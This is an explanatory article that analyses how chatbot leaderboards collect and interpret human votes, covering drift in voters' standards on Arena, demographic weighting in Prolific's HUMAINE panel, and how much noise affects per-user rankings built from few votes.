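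The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends similar checks for paid raters, including calibration tasks and periodic audits. Platforms could also separate the two kinds of verdict by asking voters which answer is better and then whether each one is acceptable. Scale AI partly does this by replacing the tie button with "both good" and "both bad".

### Labels from different years

Developers who train models on human feedback often collect absolute labels, such as whether an answer is acceptable. If they combine labels from several years, the same answer may be labeled acceptable in older data and unacceptable in newer data. Absolute labels can also hide progress. A typical model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of all battles in which voters chose "both are bad" rose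 slightly, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024.

Unlike random inconsistency, a steady drift in voters' standards does not average out over many votes. Random inconsistency affects both ratings of single answers and choices between two. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a person who rated the same neutral answer about Kanye West 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who repeated a comparison between two answers preferred the same one 68% of the time. The figure was 74% for those who had called one answer much better and 59% for those who had called it slightly better.

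Comparative votes can drift too when people's values change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained models on people's answers to moral questions and tested them on the same people's later answers. In three of four settings, the models became less accurate over time for some participants. Votes on moral questions may be more likely to drift than votes between two explanations of why the sky is blue.

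Drift in voters' absolute verdicts can also affect Arena's scores, depending on how the ranking treats votes without a winner. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two thirds of decisive votes, and each "tie" or "both are bad" counts as half a win for both. If the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%, roughly the size of the change in 2024, the gap between the models shrinks from 83 points to 66, even though voters' preference between the two has not changed. LMArena holds Mixtral 8x7B's score constant so that scores from different periods can be compared, but fixing one score can't correct for gaps that shrink across the whole scale.

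*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason not to treat draws as evidence that two models are equal. In three sets of Arena battles, 30% to 40% ended in a draw. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions than on others, but hardly more likely between models with similar ratings. Four rating systems that update after each battle generally predicted later results better when they did not update on draws, with average gains between 0.5% and 3%. A ranking that leaves out draws would also be less affected by changes in voters' standards.

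### Possible causes, and the period after August 2024

Chen and colleagues think that voters became pickier because chatbots in general improved. They draw on a theory that the psychologist Harry Helson published in 1964, in which people judge a thing against a reference level formed by everything similar they have experienced. The log is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it. The average rating of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line over these months, so anything else that grew steadily, such as news coverage of chatbots' mistakes, would fit equally well. The log also doesn't record which other chatbots a voter had used. A voter who rejects more answers may be demanding more or may have become better at spotting errors.

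Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle some of these questions. People would work with either stronger or weaker chatbots, then all rate the same saved answers. Including answers with known flaws would show whether people notice more errors or tolerate fewer.

The log ends on 14 August 2024, so we don't know whether standards have kept rising. The trend can't continue at the same pace for long, because 1.71 points a month is about 21 points a year and the share can't pass 100%. The 140k release includes "both are bad" votes from April to July 2025, but LMArena introduced a new interface on 27 May, which could have changed how people vote. The release's key fields also don't include a voter identifier, so researchers can't use it to repeat the comparison of the same voters over time.

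## What changes when voters are recruited as a sample

Arena's public records include what voters typed and which answers they preferred, but not who the voters were. Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online studies, runs a blind comparison of chatbots called HUMAINE. It chooses which groups of people to recruit as voters and records who they are. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who all work at Prolific, describe the method and the results for 28 models in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*.

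### How HUMAINE collects votes

Prolific recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. It defined 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. The target was about 1,000 people per group, according to the project's announcement, *HUMAINE* (Prolific, 2025). The groups overlap, so a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat could take part three times, once for each group, with full pay every time.

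Participants chose a topic from their own work, studies, hobbies or daily life. Each message went to two unnamed models at once, and participants had to send at least three messages before they could judge. The median conversation had six turns. Participants then picked the better model, or called a tie, on five questions: task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; trust, ethics and safety; and the overall winner.

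Sending both chatbots identical messages keeps the comparison fair at the start, but less so later. If one chatbot asks how many people are coming to dinner and the participant replies "six", the other chatbot gets an answer to a question it never asked. Petrova and colleagues preferred identical messages to separate conversations, which might become too different to compare.

The first four questions came from a pilot in which 514 Americans did six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals, and rated the chatbots on 30 scales. Ratings on many of the scales rose and fell together, so Prolific reduced the scales to four. Even those four overlap a great deal. In later data, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* found that a single factor explained 65% of the variation in the five answers. Most people seem to form one overall impression that influences all their answers.

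HUMAINE's 119,890 judgments come from about 23,978 comparisons with five answers each, or only about one comparison per participant. Researchers can use them to describe what groups prefer, but not to tell whether any one person's preferences are stable. Prolific has since brought many participants back, and by June 2026 it had at least two comparisons from each of 9,681 people.

### From votes to a census-weighted ranking

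HUMAINE uses Davidson's formula for ties, with an addition for who is voting. For each comparison, it calculates

advantage of A over B = (skill of A − skill of B) + (group adjustments of A − group adjustments of B) / √3

A model's group adjustment is the sum of three numbers, one each for the voter's age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. The advantage replaces d/2 in Davidson's formula, and each of the five questions has its own ν.

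The model is hierarchical, meaning it estimates how much groups differ in general and uses that estimate to set how much weight each group's votes get. If the age groups mostly agree, it shrinks all the age adjustments toward zero. It also starts from the assumption that differences are small, with a typical adjustment worth about 17 points on Arena's scale before any votes are counted.

Finally, it averages each model's adjustments across the groups, weighting each group by its share of the population, which is the same idea as reweighting votes. Petrova and colleagues describe these shares as census data, but neither country's census asks about party, so the political shares must come from another source.

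The three adjustments are added together, which assumes that being over 55 changes a model's appeal by the same amount for a Labour voter as for a Conservative. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption on the share of ties. In the US, particular combinations of traits accounted for 7% of the variation between age and political groups, beyond the traits' separate effects. In the UK, the figure for political and ethnic groups was 50%, but this may be mostly chance. Only 26 comparisons came from Black supporters of Reform UK, and a tie rate of 10% measured on 26 comparisons has a margin of error of nearly 12 points, which is larger than the largest deviation in the UK data (8.5 points).

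### The ranking and the ties

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3 was second. Mistral's Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3 followed with overlapping intervals, and many lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart.

The models' ranking depended on the question. Grok 3 was second on task performance but eighth on communication style. Magistral Medium was second on how smoothly the conversation went, seventh on task performance and 12th on trust, ethics and safety.

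Participants called a tie on the overall winner 10% of the time and on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time. Prolific's announcement mentions that the models may have been equally safe, or that the question may not have applied to the conversation. About 72% of conversations were requests for information, and someone who has just asked two chatbots about football has little basis for comparing their ethics. The form had no "not applicable" option, so we can't determine from the votes which explanation is right.

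News coverage has overstated what this weak measure shows. VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing* reported that the model's trust score rose from 16% to 69%. The 69% is how often Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on this question across demographic groups, not the share of people who trusted it. A model can rank first even if most voters answer the question with a tie.

### How much groups differ

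Petrova and colleagues compared each model's overall rank with its rank within each group of voters. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. They conclude that a single ranking hides real disagreement, above all between young and old.

Some of these shifts must be noise, but the paper doesn't estimate how much. Each group supplied 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, so each of the 28 models appeared roughly 130 to 190 times per group. A score based on that many evenly matched contests has a margin of error of 50 to 60 points.

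How many places that amounts to depends on how far apart the models' scores are. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports some head-to-head win rates for a later version of the ranking with 54 models. GPT-5.2 Chat, in 11th place, beats GPT-5.6 Terra, in 27th, 57% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 38th, 67% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, these rates imply a standard deviation of roughly 60 to 90 points. Among 28 models with that spread, chance alone would put a model an average of about 1.7 to 2.9 places from its true rank in a ranking based on one group's votes. The shift of 2.8 places for age falls within that range.

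The hierarchical model removes part of this noise by pulling each group toward the overall ranking. The political and ethnic groups are about as large as the age groups, yet their ranks moved only half as far, which suggests that age matters more. But the strength of the pull is estimated separately for each trait. Because the model found larger differences between age groups, it pulled them less, which also left more noise in their ranks. Subtracting 1.3 or 1.5 from 2.8 would therefore not isolate the real differences between age groups. A direct test would shuffle the age labels among participants at random, refit the model and see how far the ranks still move. Prolific has published the votes, so others could run this test.

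The age difference appeared in both countries, which is the best evidence that it is real. Magistral Medium ranked first among 18- to 34-year-olds and fifth among people over 55 in the US, and second and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people in both countries. Older participants also declared a tie for overall winner more often than the youngest did (12.5% versus 9.7%), a difference about twice its margin of error.

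The evidence on ethnicity and politics is much weaker. Prolific's 2025 announcement, based on 21,352 comparisons, described disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low. In the paper, which had about 12% more comparisons, disagreement was slightly greater between political groups than between ethnic groups. Results from small groups are even less informative about particular pairs of models. When *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* divided the votes on 15 HUMAINE models by ethnicity, the smallest group had 1,392 votes for 105 possible pairs, or about 13 votes per pair. This gives a margin of error of 27 percentage points on a win rate.

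A shift in rank can also make a small difference in taste look large. In the 2026 ranking, GPT-5.2 Chat and Terra are 16 places apart but only 49 points apart, or about 3 points per place. Prolific reports that DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the US, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models do so in the UK. At 3 points per place, a change in win rate of less than two percentage points would produce a shift that size.

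This helps to reconcile the shifts with another Prolific finding, that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. That figure covers how much raters write in their comments and which of the five questions decide their vote, rather than which model they choose. But knowing that somebody is British also barely helps to predict which model they will choose, while a tilt of one or two points across thousands of British voters can reorder the middle of a ranking. According to Prolific's announcement, the differences between groups were too small to change the order at the top fundamentally.

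Groups may differ more on questions about values. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) found that demographic groups differed significantly in which chatbot answers to personal dilemmas they preferred. Tentative phrasing was one of the features that predicted these differences. HUMAINE's participants mostly asked for information, so its results may understate disagreement about advice.

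### Comparison with Arena

Recruiting the voters made little difference to the broad rankings. HUMAINE's first results and Arena's 140k release both date from mid-2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both. Grok 4 was third in Arena's votes and fourth in HUMAINE. No Claude model made the top 20 in Arena's votes or the HUMAINE top ten listed in Storyboard18's *Here are top 10 AI models that surpass ChatGPT*.

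BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users*, however, found Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus in second and third place on Arena's own leaderboard. Newer versions of Claude or Arena's adjustment for style could explain the difference. A proper comparison would have to use the same model versions and adjustments. At least eight models appear in both public datasets, which is enough for a rough test.

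Even a clear disagreement would not show that recruited people have different tastes, because they also ask different questions. About 30% of prompts in the 140k release concerned software and AI. In HUMAINE, technical assistance made up 2.4% of conversations, and the most common subjects were health (12.9%) and sports (8.8%). This difference could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI built for advanced reasoning and long tasks, ranked 38th of 54. Bhatia notes that about four in ten votes on task performance end in a tie, because most current models can plan a trip competently. The choice then depends more on how the conversation feels.

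The effect of length also appears to differ. Prolific had a language model rate the conversations, then estimated which qualities helped an answer win, holding the overall strength of the two models constant. Doing one standard deviation better at achieving the user's goal raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. More flattery raised it to 53%, and more verbosity lowered it to 49%. On Scale AI's site, by contrast, much longer answers usually won.

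Recruited voters may be less impressed by length, but the two measures also differ. Scale AI counted tokens, whereas a language model asked about verbosity may not call a long answer verbose if it is full of useful detail. Flattery had a larger effect, 57%, when Prolific didn't account for model strength. Prolific attributes the larger effect to weak models that flatter. That can't be right, because weak models lose more often, which would make flattery look less effective.

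### PRISM and Community Alignment

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited fewer people for an earlier dataset, PRISM, but asked more of each. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models. The participants, also recruited through Prolific, included samples matched to the UK and US censuses. Each first answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held up to six conversations, some on any subject, some about their values and some on a controversial issue.

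Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a scale from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model. In one record from a public copy of the data, *prism alignment*, a participant who asked what could be done about wealth inequality rated fluency, factuality, safety, creativity and other qualities, and added that shorter blocks of text would be nice. Unlike a vote, such scores give some indication of how much better one answer was. But people use scales differently, so two people who score an answer 70 and 90 may think equally well of it.

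Kirk and colleagues found that people with different backgrounds tended to raise different topics and that the models' ranking depended on who took part and what they talked about. PRISM was designed to focus on subjects people disagree about, so its results don't show how much they disagree about recipes or spreadsheets. It has about five conversations per person, all linked to a detailed profile, which makes it much better suited than HUMAINE's first release to studying individuals. Researchers have used it to test methods for predicting personal preferences.

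The Community Alignment dataset addresses a problem that better sampling of voters can't solve. The answers voters choose between may be too alike for them to express what they want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. The people's preferences varied much more than the models' answers. If every model gives a similarly secular, individualist answer to a question about family duty, a voter with traditional views can only pick the least unsuitable one. Researchers then learn little about those views from the vote, however carefully they chose the voter.

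Zhang and colleagues addressed this by prompting a model to write a set of deliberately different answers instead of drawing each one independently. Methods that learn from preferences captured differences between people much better when they used such sets. They then collected almost 200,000 comparisons this way from annotators in the five countries. Because the choices no longer resemble those that people face with actual chatbots, the dataset is more useful for learning what people want than for ranking existing models.

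### Sites that record voters or only count them

Scale AI knows a lot about the voters in its SEAL Showdown ranking but doesn't sample them. They work on AI training data through the company's Outlier platform, whose app lets them use many chatbots for free. They can skip the comparisons that appear during their chats or opt out altogether. Each person may have only one account, and users with fewer than 20 battles account for 95.3% of the total, so a few enthusiasts can't dominate the ranking as easily as on Arena.

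Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, calls the rankings representative, but Scale AI's technical report describes no quotas or weighting that would make them so. The median user is 31, only 7.4% are 55 or older, and 88.6% have attended or are attending college. According to the report, more than half hold an advanced or professional degree, but its "professional" category includes anyone with a bachelor's degree who works in a professional field.

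Gu reports that Claude and ChatGPT share first place on most continents, and that Gemini joins them in Africa and Oceania. Gemini also rises to a tie for first among users over 50. Gemini's ties could simply reflect fewer votes, because smaller groups have wider intervals and models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. Africa and Oceania have the fewest users, with 8.6% and 2.1% of the total, and people over 50 are probably the smallest age group. But Gemini also did better with older users in HUMAINE, which makes that result more believable than the one for Oceania.

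The two panels, though recruited in different ways, also both seem to prefer the versions of OpenAI's models built for conversation. GPT-5 Chat, which is tuned for conversation, led Showdown in September 2025 after the adjustment for style. Gemini 2.5 Pro led before the adjustment and came fourth after it. In November, Scale AI reported that users ranked GPT-5 far below other models. On HUMAINE in July 2026, GPT-5 ranked 42nd and GPT-5.2 Chat ranked 11th.

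The French government's comparison site, compar:IA, neither samples its voters nor records who they are, so its votes can show which models the site's users prefer, but not which ones French people in general prefer.

| Project | Chooses voters to match a population? | Records who they are? |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | Yes, in the US and UK, with weighting | Yes |
| PRISM | Yes, for its US and UK samples | Yes |
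| Community Alignment | Yes, for the survey of 15,000 people | Yes |
| SEAL Showdown | No | Yes |
| compar:IA | No | No |

### What recruitment leaves unsolved

A paid participant has to ask something even if they have no question of their own. HUMAINE used a language model to detect one-word messages, copied text and abrupt changes of subject, and removed people after three warnings, which affected less than 1.6% of the sample. This filter can't catch someone who asks for a lasagna recipe they will never cook. That person can judge whether the recipe reads well, but won't find out if it calls for twice as much salt as it should. The three-message minimum may also lead participants to ask follow-up questions they don't need answered.

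Showdown avoids part of this problem because its comparisons interrupt conversations that people were already having, so its questions are probably more natural than HUMAINE's. Gu told Bloomberg at the launch that voting on Showdown is unpaid. But HUMAINE has the better sample of people. Showdown's voters signed up to work on AI data, and they may have learned from that work to judge answers in a particular way.

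Online panels are self-selected too, since everyone on Prolific chose to join a website that pays people to do studies. Weighting can correct the panel's mix of ages, ethnic groups and political views, but HUMAINE doesn't weight by education, income, gender or how often people use chatbots. Self-selection may be the biggest problem in the oldest group, because a 70-year-old who does paid studies online is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age. If so, HUMAINE would understate the difference between young and old. Participants who return for new models also gain experience, and experienced voters on Arena were harsher than newcomers.

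Both companies have a commercial interest in these results. Prolific sells access to its participants, and Sinha (2025), writing for the company, says that leading AI labs needed its experts to evaluate their models. Scale AI sells data to AI developers. Each introduced its ranking by arguing that sites open to everyone attract too many technology enthusiasts and that its own product solves this problem. Prolific's claims are easier to check because it publishes the votes, though it withholds the conversations. Scale AI promises not to share the votes behind its rankings, so outsiders can't test its claims about age or region.

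No sampling method can ensure that people have a settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked for one, especially about values. Researchers should therefore check whether an answer reflects a real preference before deciding how to combine it with others. HUMAINE's question about trust and ethics at least let people call a tie. A form that forced a choice would have turned many of those ties into votes for one chatbot, and weighting those votes to match the census would not have made them better evidence of what people prefer.

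Recruiting voters also costs money, which limits the number of comparisons and therefore the precision of the ranking. HUMAINE participants are paid £9 an hour and take a median of 15 minutes per comparison, so each comparison costs £2.25 in pay. At that rate, matching the 9.24 million votes behind Arena's text ranking would cost about £21 million. Each new model gets roughly 1,100 comparisons, so Bhatia advises reading Terra's 27th place as "somewhere in the twenties".

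## How much a few votes reveal about one user

A difference between age groups or languages is an average over many people, and people within a group can still disagree. To find out how much individuals differ, researchers need many votes from the same person, but few people vote that often. The battle log behind *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* contains 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, or about 3.7 votes each. The log covers 129 models, so the average voter has compared at most seven or eight of them. Even for the 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the log has about 15 votes each on pairs of unchanged models.

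The 33k release suits the purpose better because its votes cover only 20 models and come with the text of the conversations. But fewer than 1% of its users (115 of 13,383) took part in at least 25 battles.

### Personal rankings for 115 voters

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed two personal rankings for each of these 115 users, one from Elo updates with K = 32 and one from a Bradley–Terry fit, both based on Arena's public code. They compared these with the overall ranking using a rank correlation, leaving out models the user had never judged. The users had entered an average of 59 different prompts each, and the most active had entered 380.

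| | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the overall ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Lowest and highest user | −0.32 and 0.90 | −0.55 and 0.75 |
| Users below 0.5 | 80 (70%) | 108 (94%) |
| Users whose correlation differs significantly from zero | 42.6% | 9.6% |

The Bradley–Terry average is not significantly different from zero, and 66 users (57%) had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading for model selection" for most users. They think the Bradley–Terry fit captures individual preferences that Elo smooths out, so people may disagree more than the Elo figure suggests. They recommend separate rankings for different types of users, such as people who ask technical questions in formal language.

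*SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, cites both averages as evidence that rankings depend on the voters. Neither paper calculates how high the correlation would be if all 115 users had identical tastes. It would be well below 1, because a ranking based on a few votes is partly random.

### What identical tastes would produce

We can estimate that correlation with a calculation that does not appear in either paper. Each vote involves two models, so 59 votes on 20 models give each model about six battles. For evenly matched models, the standard error of a score, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is about

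standard error = 347 / √(number of battles)

in Elo points. That is about 140 points with 59 votes and 220 with 25.

These errors have to be compared with the real differences between the models. The 20 models with ratings in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), which covers most of the same period, ranged from 826 for LLaMA-13B to 1,227 for GPT-4, with a standard deviation of 110 points. If every user shared these scores and differed only by chance, the expected correlation between a personal ranking and the overall one would be

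expected correlation = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the true scores (110) and e is the standard error.

| Votes from one user | Battles per model | Standard error | Expected correlation with identical tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 220 | 0.45 |
| 34 | 3.4 | 188 | 0.50 |
| 59 | 5.9 | 143 | 0.61 |
| 103 | 10.3 | 108 | 0.71 |
| 380 | 38 | 56 | 0.89 |

Most of the 115 users belong near the top of this table. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports only 42 voters with 50 or more votes in the same release, averaging 103 votes each. The other 73 must then have averaged about 34. Combining the two groups gives an expected correlation of about 0.58, but the actual correlation for the Elo rankings averaged 0.43.

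The estimate is rough. Uneven matches, uncertainty about the opponents' scores and models that a user saw only once or twice all make the true error larger. Counting ties as half wins makes it smaller, by about a fifth if ties of both kinds were as common as in the battle log. Even if all users had identical tastes, the average would therefore probably have been between 0.5 and 0.6, so chance explains most of the distance between 0.43 and a perfect 1.

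Real differences in taste could explain the remaining gap, but the votes barely limit how large those differences could be. We can include them by adding a term d² under the square root, where d is the typical distance between one user's true scores and the overall scores. If all users had cast 59 votes, an average correlation of 0.43 would mean that their true rankings correlate with the overall ranking at just over 0.5. If they had all cast 25, the true correlation would be about 0.84. So Gârbacea and colleagues could be right that people differ a great deal, but it is also possible that most people broadly agree.

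The paper's significance tests don't help determine whether a user's tastes differ from everyone else's, because they compare each correlation with zero. With 20 models, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be significant. A user who has the same tastes as everyone else and an expected correlation of 0.5 would fall below that threshold about 40% of the time.

A reliable personal ranking takes far more votes than almost anyone casts. An expected correlation of 0.9 requires about 425 votes on these 20 models, or about 2,700 on the 129 models in the battle log if their scores were equally spread out. Models that are close in quality are even harder to rank. The top ten models of November 2026 lie within 26 points of each other, with a standard deviation of roughly 8. If someone who agreed completely with the official order cast 59 votes on those ten models alone, the resulting ranking would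 have an expected correlation of about 0.08 with that order.

### Why the Bradley–Terry figure is so low

The same votes gave an average agreement with the overall ranking of 0.43 under Elo and 0.04 under Bradley–Terry, a gap that chance alone doesn't explain. The clear agreement under Elo must come from the votes, so the Bradley–Terry fit must have failed to recover it.

The two methods estimate the same scores. Liu and colleagues show that each Elo update moves the two models' scores in the direction that makes the latest vote more probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. When they applied both methods to the pooled votes of the 42 most active voters, the methods predicted votes about equally well. Their results differ when each model has only a few battles.

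If a model has won all its battles, raising its score always makes those wins more probable, so the Bradley–Terry fit has no finite best score for it. Likewise, if a model has lost all its battles, lowering its score always makes those losses more probable. Suppose a user's votes include five wins for GPT-4 against five different models, followed by one battle in which Alpaca-13B, one of the weakest models on the site, beats GPT-4 with a better joke. The Bradley–Terry fit puts Alpaca infinitely far above GPT-4 and therefore first. Under Elo, GPT-4 ends with 1,054 points and Alpaca with 1,019, because Elo limits how many points a model can gain from one win.

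Records of all wins or all losses are common in small samples. A model with only one decisive battle always has such a record, so a single vote can put a rarely seen model at the very top or bottom of a personal ranking. Against equal opponents and without ties, the chance of such a record is 50% with two battles, 25% with three and 3% with six. The fit can also fail for a whole group of models if none of them has ever lost to a model outside the group.

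In practice, the software stops once further changes become small enough, so an unbeaten model's score depends on the threshold the programmer chose. The threshold hardly matters on the full data of 511,252 battles, where a stricter one moved Claude 3 Opus by a quarter of a point. LMSYS reported this in *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, after eduagarcia asked about a small mismatch between published scores and LMSYS traced it to the threshold. LMSYS also confirmed that it fitted the scores without a penalty on extreme values.

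One version of Arena's code, reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), would cause a further problem. It adds up separate tables of wins for the left answer, wins for the right answer and ties, and skips any pair of models that has no entry in one of the tables. In effect, both models must have won, lost and tied at least once on each side of the screen. The code was written for half a million votes, and models with thousands of battles meet this condition easily, but hardly any would meet it in a set of 59 votes. This version would have left many of the 115 users with no scores, so Gârbacea and colleagues probably used a different one.

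The paper's explanation, that Elo smooths personal rankings toward the overall one, doesn't fit its method. Each user's Elo scores start at 1,000 for every model and are calculated only from that user's votes. This can pull the scores toward equality, but not toward the overall ranking, because the calculation includes no information about other users' preferences.

A standard remedy is to add a penalty for extreme scores. A hierarchical model like HUMAINE's goes further and pulls each user's scores toward the average across all users, which gives more sensible rankings for people with few votes. But these rankings can't serve as evidence that people agree, because the method itself makes users' scores more similar.

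### Topics, writing style and the prediction test

Gârbacea and colleagues also looked for reasons why users might prefer different models. They sorted all prompts into ten shared topics and described each user by the average topic mix of their prompts. Some users kept to a few subjects. User 1338, for example, asked mostly about history, government and civilization. In a separate, more detailed analysis, user 13046's prompts covered more than 20 topics.

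A program scored the users' writing style on 768 features, such as a blunt tone or missing articles. The users formed three clusters, one with formal, complete sentences, one with informal fragments and one in between. A further analysis found six styles, which language models labeled theatrical, academic, fervent, hostile, inquisitive and fragmented. Llama 3 8B also wrote ten descriptions of each user's style. It described user 9965, for example, as fond of wordplay and metaphors.

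These analyses show that people differ in what they ask and how they ask it, but that alone doesn't show that they prefer different models. A person who types in fragments may like the same answers as one who writes full sentences. To test whether topics and style predict preferences, Gârbacea and colleagues trained neural networks on 97 users to predict each user's personal scores for the 20 models, then tested the networks on the other 18 users. The baseline predicted the training users' average scores for every test user.

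| Scores to predict | Average error of the baseline | Average error with topic and style | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.688 | 0.450 | 35% |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.510 | 0.450 | 12% |

The errors are in standard deviations. The result is weaker evidence for predictable tastes than it looks, because the 18 users were not fully held out. Gârbacea and colleagues searched for the network designs that gave the lowest error on these same 18 people, so the designs may fit their quirks. This could easily happen with 778 features per user and only 97 users to learn from.

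The Elo result is also surprisingly good. If the errors follow a bell curve, reducing them by 35% means that topic and style explain about 58% of the variation between users' scores. Much of that variation should be chance, which no description of a user can predict.

A network can also beat this baseline without learning anything about the user. The baseline uses the mean, but the median is the constant guess with the lowest average error. Perfect records produce extreme Bradley–Terry scores that can pull the mean far from the median, so a network that guesses near the median for everyone would have a lower error. A fairer test would use only the 97 training users to choose the design, add a median baseline, and repeat the whole procedure with many different groups of 18 users.

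### Taste or carelessness

Liu and colleagues worked with the same release but treated disagreement with the majority as a lack of ability. Their model gives each voter k a number, θ:

log-odds that voter k prefers A to B = θ × (score of A − score of B)

A voter with a high θ follows the shared ranking closely. If θ is zero, the voter's choices are unrelated to the ranking, and if it is negative, the voter tends to choose the lower-ranked model.

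They compared predictions with and without this number, θ, on the votes of the 42 busiest voters. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that the model gave the left answer higher odds in a random vote for the left answer than in a random vote for the right. Guessing would score 0.5. The shared ranking alone scored 0.750, and the version with θ scored 0.758, with a typical variation of about 0.007 in each figure. The shared ranking therefore predicted these people's votes much better than guessing, and knowing who voted improved the predictions little.

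This is some evidence against the claim that the overall ranking misleads most users, at least among the busiest ones. It doesn't rule out personal tastes, because a single θ can't represent someone who follows the shared ranking except for a fondness for Claude. Capturing that would require a separate adjustment for each pair of voter and chatbot, which the same shortage of votes would make hard to estimate.

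Liu and colleagues also reversed some voters' votes, turned them into ties or partly randomized them. Their method identified these voters with an accuracy score of about 90% or more. Liu and colleagues propose warning or excluding real voters to whom the method assigns low values. Like LMSYS's test for voters who keep disagreeing with the crowd, this would also flag sincere people with unusual tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues want to measure those people's disagreement.

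A chart in *am-ELO* shows four active voters giving conflicting scores to five mid-ranked models. All four, including users 9965 and 13046, are also among the 115 in *Personalized Benchmarking*. The five models were within 92 points of each other on LMSYS's June leaderboard, and even the most active user's scores have a standard error of more than 50 points. The four voters' lines on the chart would therefore probably cross even if the voters agreed.

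### Frequent voters

The people with enough votes for a personal ranking are not typical of Arena's users, let alone of the public. These 115 users make up less than 1% of the people in the release but cast about a fifth of its votes. They used the site heavily during its first two months, when it was mostly known to people who follow AI closely. In the battle log, experienced voters were also more likely to reject both answers. The analysis covers only English prompts.

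Some of the 115 users may also each be several people sharing a network address. If their tastes differ, their votes partly cancel out, and the combined ranking tends to look more like everyone else's. Shared addresses would hide real differences between people, even though the small number of votes exaggerates those differences.

The newer 140k release doesn't identify voters, so it can't show how much a few votes reveal about one user. Moondra and colleagues treated every vote in it as a separate user.

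### Separating taste from noise

Researchers could run several better tests on the 33k release. The simplest is to shuffle the 115 users' votes at random among 115 made-up users with the same numbers of votes. The made-up users have no tastes of their own, so their average correlation with the overall ranking shows what to expect from chance. If that average were also about 0.43, the real users' figure would be no evidence of personal taste. If it were 0.6, the real users' lower correlation would need an explanation other than chance.

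A simulation can check the method. It would keep every battle that each user judged but draw the winner at random, using the win probabilities from the overall ranking, so that every simulated user had identical tastes. Researchers would then compute the personal rankings with the same code as before. If the Bradley–Terry correlation stayed near 0.04, the original 0.04 would not be evidence that real users' tastes differ.

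Another test, called split-half reliability, divides one person's votes into two random halves, computes a ranking from each and measures how well they agree. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, does this for a whole group of annotators. It splits the material they judged, estimates from each half how much they like four possible positions for an ad, and averages the results over 100 random splits. Because half the data gives a noisier result than all of it, the study applies the Spearman–Brown formula:

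reliability of all the votes = 2r / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between the halves. For an Arena user with 59 votes and the same tastes as everyone else, r would be about 0.23, which gives a reliability of 0.37. The square root of that is 0.61, the same ceiling as in the table above.

Someone who agrees with everyone also votes consistently, so high reliability alone would not prove that a user has unusual tastes. Researchers would also have to subtract each chatbot's overall score from the user's score for it in each half of the votes. If the user rates Claude above its overall score in both halves, the preference is probably real. If all users had identical tastes, these differences would have an average correlation of about zero between the halves.

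One user's result would be very uncertain, but the average over 115 users would have a margin of error of about 0.05. That is precise enough to detect large differences in taste, though perhaps not small ones. All copies of the same prompt should go into the same half. Otherwise, a user who asks one question four times could appear consistent just because of that question.

Even when a user's votes consistently differ from other people's, the difference can come from the questions they ask rather than their preferences. User 1338 might keep favoring a model that is good at history because they often ask about history, and everyone else might favor it if they did the same.

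The most direct test is to show people the same two saved answers again after some time. In an earlier study of repeated comparisons, people chose the same answer 68% of the time. Personal taste would account for very little if two different people agreed on the same pairs 66% of the time, but much more if they agreed only 55% of the time. Arena's battle log can't replace such an experiment. It contains 3,437 cases in which the same identifier was used to judge the same two models more than a month apart, but the prompts and answers were usually different, and the cases come from only 1,292 identifiers.

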